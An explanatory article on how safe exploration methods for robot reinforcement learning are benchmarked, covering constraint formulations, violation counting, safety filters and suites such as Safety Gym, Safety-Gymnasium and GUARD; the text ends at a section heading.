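# Benchmark suites and shared protocols for comparing safe exploration methods on robots

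## Why results on safe exploration are hard to compare

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while keeping harmful events rare or absent. The problem is most pressing in robotics, where a machine trying out movements can break its own parts, damage its surroundings or injure someone. Researchers have proposed many methods for limiting this harm, and they compare them using benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of (mostly simulated) tasks with scoring rules. More rarely, they use physical robots that several laboratories share.

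Results are still hard to compare. Two papers can both report few violations, meaning events that break a stated safety condition, and have almost nothing else in common.

### Trial and error, in a simulator and on a robot

Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each short time step, the program reads the robot's sensors, chooses an action (such as a target angle for each joint) and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, and the program learns by changing it to collect more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the robot finishes, fails or runs out of time. The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return. A training run is the whole course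 of learning and may take thousands of episodes. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, so training a method with five seeds gives five independent runs.

Much of that randomness is for exploration. A program has to try an unfamiliar action to learn whether it works better than its current best one, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. Many algorithms start by choosing actions entirely at random.

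An unsafe action does no harm in a simulator, because the software resets the scene and carries on. Researchers typically trained mostly or entirely in simulation for this reason, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) observed in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the Safety Gym suite. Simulators are also fast. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) gave each training run 500 million time steps in *CRAX*, a simulated benchmark that runs on graphics processors.

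Learning on a physical robot is slow and wears out the hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot designed to survive learning from scratch. Each run lasted 80 minutes. One of the two algorithms took a step every 0.12 seconds, or about 40,000 steps per run. At that rate, 500 million steps would take nearly two years of continuous walking. During development, repeated impacts wore down the feet, the stress of walking fractured a hip cover, leg housings cracked, and plastic gears wore down in the cheaper motors. One leg broke during a learning experiment and was found to be missing a screw. The team cut the initial phase of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot.

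That robot is small, durable and cheap to repair. On a full-scale humanoid, a fall can do catastrophic damage to sensors, actuators and structural parts, according to *SafeFall* (2025). Laboratories usually hang a humanoid from a gantry while it learns, but Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, point out that the gantry restricts the movements the robot can try and keeps pulling it off balance. They supported theirs with a robot arm and elastic ropes instead. Robots that handle objects can also collide with things or apply too much force. *SLAC* (2025) penalizes both in simulated pre-training so that the real robot will not do irreversible damage later. The most serious harm a robot can cause is injury to a person nearby.

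Learning only in simulation would avoid these problems where a good enough simulator exists. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real systems have no such simulator, so the learner has nowhere else to practice and must behave acceptably from the start. Even a fairly good simulator can rank policies wrongly. When Lupu and colleagues moved ten walking policies from simulation to the robot, all of them walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth.

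### The usual formula, and what it leaves out

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but someone has to guess the size of the penalty. If it is too small, harmful behavior still yields more reward, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues therefore proposed to specify safety separately from the task and to make the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the standard formalism. The CMDP is still the standard, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, presents constrained learning in this form.

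A CMDP adds a second number to the reward. At each time step $t$ the learner receives a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, which the test assigns to unsafe behavior. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d .$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ would produce. A designer chooses the cost limit $d$, which is the highest expected cost allowed per episode. Some papers give later steps less weight, and a CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit.

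Suppose a robot arm has to press a plug into a socket without pushing harder than 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-liter bottle of water. An episode lasts 200 steps. The cost is 1 on every step where the force exceeds 20 newtons and 0 on every other step, and the designer limits the total cost per episode to $d = 5$. A fast policy earns an average return of 90 but exceeds 20 newtons on 12 steps per episode. A moderate policy earns 75 and exceeds it on 4 steps, and a gentle policy earns 50 and never exceeds it. The fast policy is ruled out because its cost of 12 is over the limit. The moderate policy is the solution because it has the higher return of the remaining two, and the gentle policy's extra caution doesn't affect the choice.

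The limit applies to an average across episodes. The moderate policy would still score 4 if it stayed within the force limit in nineteen of twenty episodes but exceeded it for 80 steps in the other while pressing on the socket. Other kinds of constraint rule out such cases.

A larger gap is that the CMDP formula describes the policy wanted at the end of training, but not how the learner should reach it. Suppose two methods both arrive at the moderate policy after 1,000 episodes. With the first, the arm averages 60 steps over the force limit in each of the first 300 episodes and 4 in each of the rest, for a total of 20,800. With the second, it averages 4 throughout, for a total of 4,000. The two results are identical as solutions to the CMDP. Ray and colleagues, who support the framework, conceded that it "does not, by itself, describe ways to evaluate or attain constraint-satisfying exploration".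 Earlier researchers had improvised. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted how often the learner entered an undesired state over the whole of training.

It is possible to write the missing demand down. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, number the training episodes from 1 to $N$, write $\pi_n$ for the policy that the robot uses in episode $n$, and require

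$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}\!\left[\sum_{t} c_t\right] \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N .$$

(Their version discounts later steps.) In the example, the second method satisfies this condition if its expected cost is 4 in every episode, while the first violates it 300 times. The condition constrains only the average cost, so individual episodes can still go wrong, but it applies during learning as well as to the learned policy.

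### Three questions that papers merge

A claim that a method is safe may concern the safety of the final policy, the safety of the training, or what the method had to work with before it started.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) found that many benchmarks compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. CRAX, a recent benchmark, does the same in its main results. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below 25, and they report violations during training in an appendix. This is sensible for anyone who intends to train in a simulator and install only the finished policy on a robot, because violations in simulation do no harm. But anyone who intends to train on the robot mainly needs to know about violations during training, which these comparisons leave out.

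The two kinds of safety do come apart. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues sorted existing work into approaches that keep to the constraints during training and approaches that break them in training yet end with a policy that respects them, and they recommended counting violations in both phases. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) likewise treats the violations of the learning period and the expected violations of the final policy as separate quantities, both of which matter. Separation also works in the other direction. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method meant to reduce falls on the way to a policy without changing what the finished policy is able to do, so a test of the final policy alone would miss its purpose. (Its falls are all simulated; the step to hardware is future work.)

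Prior knowledge is whatever a method receives before training: a model of how the robot moves, a known constraint, a safe starting policy, recorded data. It gets less attention than the other two questions and probably explains more of the differences between published results. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of methods from both control theory and reinforcement learning, build it into their definition of the problem. They describe safe learning as a mapping

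$$(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto \pi ,$$

in which $\mathcal{P}$ is the prior knowledge, $\mathcal{D}$ the data that the robot collects and $\pi$ the resulting policy. How much safety anyone can guarantee, they write, inevitably depends on how much prior knowledge is available.

Safe exploration methods differ a good deal in what they know about the robot before learning begins. Some start with a model of the robot's dynamics and correct it with data, so they can guarantee that the robot satisfies its constraints, at least with high probability. Others usually start without a model, and often without knowing the constraints, and can only discourage unsafe behavior. A third group adds a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a constraint. The filter needs a model and a bound on the model's error. A learner that starts without a model has to learn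 from experience what the other two kinds already know, so a higher number of violations may be weak evidence that its learning algorithm is worse.

Recent strong results depended on different kinds of outside help. Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five seeds, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. But that starting policy came from a physics-based simulator, and the method's mathematical guarantee assumes a starting policy that already meets the constraint. SafeExplorer relies on a hand-designed safe region and recovery controller. Hu and colleagues trained one humanoid to walk and to swing from ropes. It started walking with a policy trained in simulation and learned swinging from scratch, with a robot arm there to hold it in both tasks.

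Using prior knowledge is reasonable, since anyone who puts a learning robot to work will want to use all the knowledge available. But a violation count is hard to interpret unless readers know what the method started with. Researchers can also control for the difference. In their simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues gave the same starting policy to every baseline, meaning each existing method they ran alongside their own. Recorded data raises a further difficulty, because a count that begins when the new method takes over omits any damage the robot did during data collection.

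### Two laboratories, each with few violations

The following two reports are invented, but each is of an ordinary kind.

The first laboratory teaches a four-legged robot to walk faster and counts each fall as a violation. The robot starts with a policy trained in a simulator, where it fell many thousands of times, and then learns on the laboratory floor for 20 minutes at 50 steps per second. It falls four times and lies on the ground for two seconds each time, and the laboratory reports "only four violations".

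The second laboratory teaches an arm to press plugs into sockets. It defines a violation as a time step with a contact force above 20 newtons. The arm starts with only the permitted range of its joints as prior information and learns for ten hours at 20 steps per second. It pushes too hard 90 times, for four steps each time. The laboratory reports violations on "only 0.05% of time steps".

A reader who had both sets of logs could apply each counting rule to both robots:

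| Counting rule | Walking robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate events | 4 | 90 |
| Events per hour | 12 | 9 |
| Time steps in violation | 400 | 360 |
| Share of all time steps | 0.67% | 0.05% |

The walking robot is more than twenty times safer than the arm when counting separate events, but the arm is thirteen times safer when measuring the share of time steps. The measures in the two middle rows put them close together. Each laboratory published the figure that makes its results look better, quite possibly without noticing, because each used the rule that seemed natural for its task.

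The two results would be hard to compare even if both laboratories used the same counting rule. A fall can crack a leg, whereas a push slightly above 20 newtons may do no damage, so equal counts need not mean equal harm. The walking robot's worst falls happened in a simulator, where nobody counted them. The arm did all its learning outside simulation, where its violations counted, but it also had thirty times as long to learn. If most of its violations came in the first hour, the nine hours that followed, with few violations, lowered its average rate. Neither laboratory repeated its run, so luck may account for part of either figure.

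To support a ranking, a comparison has to fix the following:

1. The condition that counts as a violation, and the rule for counting it.
2. The simulated tasks on which every method runs, with the same robots and the same cost limits.
3. The measure of harm during training, which has to cover everything the robot did while learning and not just separate test episodes.
4. The level of harm at which to compare performance, because a robot that barely moves will break few rules and learn very little. Prior knowledge belongs here too: each method should start with the same, or the authors should say exactly how the starting points differ.
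5. The number of independent runs.
6. The physical robot, if the claim is about robots, since a ranking from simulation may not survive the move.
7. The contents of the written report, which must let another laboratory check all of the above.

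## Deciding what counts as a violation

To count violations, researchers need a cost signal, which turns what happens to the robot into a number, and a constraint, which sets a limit on that number. They choose both before training starts, and their choice changes the count and which methods do well.

### Five forms of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, some of which differ only in detail. Four broad forms from the survey matter most for robots, along with a limit on the worst outcomes, which is not among the seven. The same behavior can violate one of these constraints and satisfy another.

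In the plug arm example, the force limit is 20 newtons. A steady policy exceeds the limit on 4 steps in every episode. An erratic policy exceeds it on 80 steps in one episode out of twenty and never in the rest, so both average a cost of 4 per episode.

Both policies pass the standard CMDP constraint, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$, with $d = 5$. This form suits harm that builds up gradually. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give wear and battery use as examples. It also suits the most common algorithms, because cost adds up over an episode in the same way as reward. Lagrangian methods can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. They raise the multiplier while the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below.

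A limit at every step applies to each moment separately:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[c_t \le \xi_t\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t .$$

The threshold $\xi_t$ can change during the episode. If the cost is the speed of the arm's hand, for instance, the threshold might be 1 meter per second in general and 0.25 meters per second while a person is within reach. Both plug policies fail if the force must stay below 20 newtons on every step. A limit on every step favors safety filters and other methods that correct single actions, because they can check the next step before the robot takes it. A milder version limits only the expected cost at each step.

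The form of the constraint strongly affects whether a method can guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues listed 17 representative works that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, and only one has a guarantee that holds during training. Of the eight they listed for a fixed limit at every step, seven have such a guarantee. Methods that certify safety while refining a model of the robot generally also need a set of states known to be safe and a backup controller, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

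A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t\right] \le \delta ,$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$. A drone operator might accept a collision on one flight in a hundred. With $\delta = 0.1$ the erratic plug policy passes, because only 5% of its episodes contain a violation, and the steady policy fails, because all of them do. That verdict makes sense if the first hard push ruins the plug. It makes little sense if each further step does more damage.

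Chance constraints are difficult to optimize directly, so most methods use a stricter substitute. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t\right] \;\le\; \sum_{t} \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[s_t \text{ is unsafe}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{number of unsafe steps}\right].$$

Keeping the right-hand side below $\delta$ is therefore enough, but it can be much stricter than necessary. For the erratic policy, the left-hand side is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 4. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a substitute of this kind to train a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation before moving the policies to hardware. The humanoid's episodes had 500 steps, so if $\delta$ were 0.05, the substitute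 would allow an average of one unsafe step in 10,000.

An almost-sure constraint, $\mathbb{P}_{\pi}[\sum_t c_t \le d] = 1$, applies the limit to the actual total in every episode. It would suit a motor that burns out once it has absorbed a certain amount of heat. With $d = 5$, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. *Saute RL* (2022) calls this formulation much stronger than a limit on the average or on the worst outcomes. The constraint favors methods that track how much of the limit remains and give that number to the policy, so the robot can behave more cautiously as it shrinks.

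Setting $d = 0$ forbids all violations. Wagner and colleagues argue that this is the only honest specification where a violation is a catastrophe, such as a collision with a person, since no amount of it is acceptable. Existing algorithms handle a zero limit poorly. Because costs are never negative, a Lagrangian method can never lower its multiplier under this limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the limit, tends to produce policies that are safe but useless. On one simulated navigation task, CPO finished 86% of episodes without a violation but had a negative average return. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used Lagrangian method, had a positive return but finished only 47% of episodes without a violation. The method that Wagner and colleagues propose reached 68% with a positive return. No method came near perfect safety on the harder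 tasks.

The remaining form limits the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left(\textstyle\sum_t c_t\right) \le d .$$

A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Ray and colleagues mention it as an extension of the CMDP. It suits a walking robot that is usually fine but occasionally has a very bad fall. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the steady policy scores 4 and the erratic one 80. Unlike an almost-sure constraint, CVaR allows violations that are rare enough. If one episode in 10,000 has 80 bad steps and the rest have none, the score is 0.16. The constraint favors methods that estimate the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average. Checking it takes a lot of data, because a hundred test episodes contain just five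 from the worst 5%.

| Constraint | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 5 | passes (4) | passes (4) |
| Force at most 20 N on every step | fails | fails |
| Any violation in at most 10% of episodes | fails (100%) | passes (5%) |
| Total cost at most 5 in every episode | passes (4) | fails (80) |
| Average cost of the worst 5% at most 5 | passes (4) | fails (80) |

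None of these formulas specifies which episodes it covers. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires almost-sure safety even during training. Wagner and colleagues require it only of the finished policy and assume that training happens where violations do no harm. Papers can use the term "hard constraints" for either requirement.

### What the cost measures

The simplest cost signal is a yes/no indicator, which is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym uses it by default. If a robot breaks two rules at once, for example by touching a fragile object while standing in a forbidden zone, Safety Gym can either add the costs to get 2 or report a single 1 whenever any cost is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the single 1 in their experiments.

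Indicators are easy to define and to compare across tasks, but they don't measure severity. With a limit of 20 newtons, a push of 21 newtons counts the same as a push of 200. Indicators also give a learner no warning as it approaches the limit. A cost that grows with the size of the breach, such as $c_t = \max(F_t - 20,\, 0)$ for a contact force of $F_t$ newtons, measures severity but still gives no warning. It also has a unit, so totals can't be compared between a task that measures newtons and one that measures degrees of tilt.

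A study need not report the cost that works best for training. When Mestres and colleagues gave their learner one yes/no result per episode, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They switched to a per-step cost that rises slightly as the robot nears the edge of the safe region and jumps once it crosses. Their graphs still show the share of episodes with at least one violation. Readers can interpret that share without knowing how they shaped the cost, but they need the definition of the safe region. For the walking humanoid, a violation meant that its base dropped below 0.67 meters, its tilt went outside set angles or its center of pressure left the area its feet cover, any of which can happen without a fall.

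A cost can also estimate the harm itself. The simulated benchmark that Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, built for household robots gives the robot and every tracked object a health score that starts at 100 and only falls. At each step the software works out mechanical damage from the contact forces on each part:

$$D_t = \Lambda \max\left(a F_{\parallel} + b F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\right).$$

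$F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, which is large in a collision. $F_{\perp}$ is the rest of the contact force, which is large when something squeezes or presses steadily. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how sensitive the part is to each, $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that. An egg gets a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$. Damage from heat and liquid follows similar formulas, based on temperatures outside a tolerated range and on the amount of liquid touching the part. An object's health is the lowest health among its parts.

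Suppose a part can withstand 20 newtons and loses half a point of health per step for each newton above that. Four steps at 30 newtons and forty steps at 21 newtons both remove 20 points. An indicator, which counts only the steps above the limit, would score them 4 and 40.

The benchmark has 32 tasks across two simulators, and most of them allow a quick solution that breaks something. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, an Nvidia model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but without damage in only 8%. In reinforcement learning, subtracting damage from the reward raised the rate of safe completion from 20% to 100% for a robot moving a cup of water, and from almost zero to over 80% for one learning from scratch to place a plate. Those figures describe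 finished policies in simulation, so we can infer little from them about how much a robot would break while learning.

Such a cost comes closest to what people care about, but it has the most adjustable parts. Someone has to set the parameters for each object, and the formulas only approximate how things break. The threshold for calling an episode safe also varied within the paper. One set of experiments required every object to keep its health above 95, while the GR00T tests allowed no damage at all. No sensor measures health on a physical Franka arm, so the team judged by eye whether the arm had toppled a fragile object or spilled water on a laptop. By that standard, a policy trained on demonstrations with little simulated damage behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained on demonstrations by people who had no damage readout. The difference is large enough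 to suggest that the simulated score is related to real-world safety, but health points cannot yet be measured on hardware.

### Zero violations, with a filter

A safety filter can reduce the violation count to zero without making the learned policy any safer. Oh and colleagues proved a result that shows why filters are attractive and what a count of zero does not measure.

Their theorem concerns the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. A car too close to a wall to brake in time is outside this set even before it hits anything. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the robot out of the set. The policy trains in an environment with the filter built in, where proposing action $a$ in state $s$ has the effect and reward of the filtered action $\phi(s, a)$. Any learning algorithm then stays safe throughout training, and an algorithm that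 converges on ordinary problems of this kind still converges. The best policy it can find, run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy, because the filter does not change safe actions and everything the robot can do through it is safe.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and never changes, that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the robot's dynamics stay fixed. Gears that wear down during training, as the Open Ant's did, would violate the last assumption.

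Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks for a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a state known to be safe. For this car, standing still is such a state, but a two-legged robot has no equally simple equivalent. With this filter, the car had no violations in 100,000 steps of training on one task and 150,000 on the other. A second filter, which needed less computation and relied on a learned estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm without a filter. Returns with either filter matched or beat those of both baselines. The violation counts exclude any crashes during the separate reinforcement learning in the simulator that produced the fallback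 maneuver and the safety estimate.

The count of zero violations is a result of the policy and the filter together. Suppose two policies drive a car toward a wall. One proposes to brake, and the other proposes full speed but the filter brakes instead. The car's motion and the rewards are the same in both runs, and neither run contains a violation, so training can't favor the policy that brakes. Without the filter, the second car would hit the wall. The theorem is consistent with this because its guarantee of good behavior holds only when the same filter stays in place after training.

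Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) warned about this dependence in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, the paper behind the real-world RL suite. Designers often wrap a learned controller in a watchdog that takes over when something goes wrong. The controller still needs information about the constraints, they wrote, to avoid solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". The theorem shows that such reliance does not reduce long-run return if the filter is perfect and permanent. Few filters on physical robots are perfect, and the cheaper filter in the car experiments was not, so the warning still applies to most of the cases relevant here. Earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues also found that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter can trigger it repeatedly, making the robot swing back and forth.

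A study that uses a filter should therefore report how many steps the filter changed the action on, and preferably by how much, since trimming a speed by 1% is different from reversing a motor. These corrections are not violations, because an overcautious filter will make many of them when nothing is wrong. But their number should fall during training if the policy itself is learning to stay safe. Running the finished policy in simulation without the filter is a more direct test.

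### Stops, rescues and near misses

Violation counts also leave out falls prevented by an operator, a gantry, or a robot arm like the one that held Hu and colleagues' humanoid. An emergency stop can prevent a violation and also shortens the time in which others could occur. If one operator stops the robot at the first wobble and another waits until it is clearly falling, the first will report fewer falls for the same policy. Listing interventions and stops next to the violations, with the reason for each, makes this difference visible. The reasons matter because some stops, such as one to reattach a loose cable, have nothing to do with the policy.

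Counting near misses requires a measure of distance from the limit. Oh and colleagues define failure with a margin function that is negative in a failure state and positive elsewhere, so its lowest value in an episode shows how close the robot came to failing. Mestres and colleagues penalized one of their baselines whenever the drone was predicted to enter the safety margin around an obstacle within half a second, and the same test could be used to count near misses. Near misses are particularly useful on hardware, where a short experiment may contain no violations, because they can still show which of two methods avoided violations by luck.

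### One log, four totals

Suppose the plug arm records five episodes of 200 steps, or 1,000 steps in all. In the first episode, it presses at 22 newtons for 40 steps. In the third, it hits the socket at 60 newtons for 4 steps and later pushes at 25 newtons for 6 steps. The force otherwise stays below 20 newtons. A safety filter slows the arm 12 times. Ten steps before the end, the operator sees a colleague reaching toward the socket and presses the emergency stop.

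| Definition | Total |
|---|---|
| Steps with a force above 20 N | 50 |
| Episodes with at least one such step | 2 |
| Newtons above the limit, added up over all steps | 270 |
| Filter corrections and emergency stops | 13 |

The long, gentle press accounts for 40 of the 50 unsafe steps but only 80 of the 270 newtons. The knock, which is the event most likely to have cracked the socket, adds 4 steps to the first total and 160 newtons to the third. It doesn't change the number of episodes, because the later push would have marked that episode anyway. The moment when someone could have been hurt appears only in the last row. Anyone can calculate all four totals afterward if the laboratory saved the force and the filter's action at every step, along with a note of the stop, but the 270 and the 13 can't be recovered from a yes/no flag for each step.

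## Safety Gym, its successors and the OmniSafe library

Many researchers never design a cost signal, because their benchmark suite provides one. The usual format comes from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2019. Later suites changed the robots, physics software and algorithms, but most kept the separate cost signal and the navigation tasks. Most also kept the cost limit, though there was less reason to keep it.

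### The format that Safety Gym set

A Safety Gym task puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two driven wheels, which it must coordinate to steer, and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Every robot can attempt three tasks: moving to a goal (Goal), pressing the highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box to a goal (Push). A new target appears after each success, so the return roughly reflects how many targets the robot reaches in a 1,000-step episode.

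The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard (a marked circle on the ground), touches a fragile vase or a pillar, presses the wrong button or runs into a moving object called a gremlin. Level 0 of each task has none of these, Level 1 has some and Level 2 has many. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. The software rearranges the objects at random before every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing one safe route.

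At each step, the software returns the reward separately from the costs, which include one for each kind of unsafe contact and a combined cost. An ordinary learning algorithm can run without using the costs, so unconstrained baselines are easy to include. The designers also chose to assign no cost to some contacts, such as hitting the one vase in Level 1 of Goal.

### Scores relative to PPO

A good return on one task may be a poor one on another, so Ray and colleagues scaled their results before averaging them. Their reference was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. If a method ends training with average return $J_r$ and average cost $J_c$ per episode, its normalized return and normalized violation are

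$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

They normalized the cost rate in the same way as the return.

Suppose PPO earns a return of 20 with a cost of 85, and the cost limit is 25. A method that earns a return of 12 with a cost of 40 has a normalized return of 12/20, or 0.6, and a normalized violation of (40 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.25. Any method with a cost of 25 or less has a violation of zero.

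The published results average three seeds on each environment. TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, is another algorithm that ignores the cost.

| Method | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
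| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit but earned only about a quarter of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only 41% of the excess cost. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned no return, and CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO did. Doggo could walk well when trained without constraints, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid things at the same time.

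CPO's result was a surprise because Joshua Achiam, a co-author of the Safety Gym paper, had introduced CPO two years earlier and found that it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO's updates, which mattered more on these harder tasks. Their version of CPO also left out the original's learned failure predictor. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that the scores might not be the best each could achieve.

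### How 25 became the customary limit

Safety Gym supplies a cost at each step but does not set a cost limit. Ray and colleagues thought the system's designer should choose the limit. In their own experiments they used $d = 25$ throughout, without explaining the choice. This limit allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode.

Later developers copied the cost limit of 25, which applies to every safe method in Safety-Gymnasium's published results, in OmniSafe's, and in the main results of CRAX, the 2026 benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues. A shared limit helps comparison only if the rest of the task stays the same. CRAX episodes last 200 steps on one task and 2,000 on others, so the limit allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the first case and 0.0125 in the second. Some CRAX costs also grow with the severity of the breach, whereas Safety Gym's are binary.

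A robot that touches a vase on 24 steps of every episode stays within the limit of 25, so the limit is not in itself a safety standard. A study that uses this limit should state how much unsafe behavior it allows on the study's own task, either as a share of time steps or in physical units.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) moved the format to Bullet, a free physics engine. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) credit it with high-fidelity robots but point out that it has few robot types, only navigation tasks and four safe learning methods.

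Safety-Gymnasium is the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to Tomilin and colleagues. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym because it connected to its physics engine, MuJoCo, through a software package that had been unsupported since 2021. They added a race car, a four-legged "ant", tasks for several cooperating learners, camera input, and a pair of simulated hands that throw and catch a ball while keeping a finger within set joint angles. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had tended to oscillate, so scores on tasks with the same name in the two suites are not strictly comparable.

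The most important addition may be the velocity tasks, in which a standard simulated walker or swimmer earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. These tasks proved much easier than navigation. PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO on them, and the safe algorithms performed similarly. Their results varied more on the navigation tasks, and many earned almost no reward on the denser layouts. In Level 2 of Goal with the Car robot, PPO scored 31.6 at a cost of 216, while the best safe method scored 3.6 and still exceeded the cost limit. A paper that reports only velocity tasks therefore omits the tasks on which most methods do poorly.

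These results come from SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that Ji and colleagues released with the suite. Like Ray and colleagues, they divided each algorithm's reward by PPO's. PPO's reward can be a poor baseline, because PPO ignores the cost but doesn't necessarily find the best policy for reward. In Level 1 of Push with the Point robot, PPO earned only 0.82, so a safe method that earned 4.35 got a normalized reward of 5.30. A score that high on one task can dominate an average.

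GUARD extends Safety Gym to 11 robots, including a drone, two arms and a humanoid. It also has tasks such as chasing moving targets and keeping them out of a protected area, and hazards called ghosts that slowly pursue the robot. Zhao and colleagues built all seven safe methods on TRPO, with the same networks and training procedure, so that the methods differ mainly in how they handle safety. Even with the cost limit set to zero, CPO, a variant of it and the Lagrangian methods all struggled to reach zero violations.

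The best approach depended on the robot. On the simulated arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task, while methods that correct each action with a learned safety filter did well on both reward and cost. On legged robots, the Lagrangian methods were the safest and the filters often failed. One filter assumes that the cost changes in proportion to the action, which worked for the drone and the three-joint arm but not for the ant. The filter methods also ran without any constraint for the first third of training to collect data for their safety estimates. On a physical robot, nothing would limit the damage during that period.

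The suites also report cost in different forms. The last column shows how each would report a policy that averages a cost of 30 on a task where the unconstrained reference algorithm averages 125.

| Suite | Cost limit | Form of the reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 25 | Excess over the limit, divided by PPO's excess | 0.05 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 25 | Cost divided by the limit | 1.2 |
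| GUARD | 0 | Cost divided by TRPO's | 0.24 |
| CRAX | 25 | Average cost per episode | 30 |

### What OmniSafe standardizes

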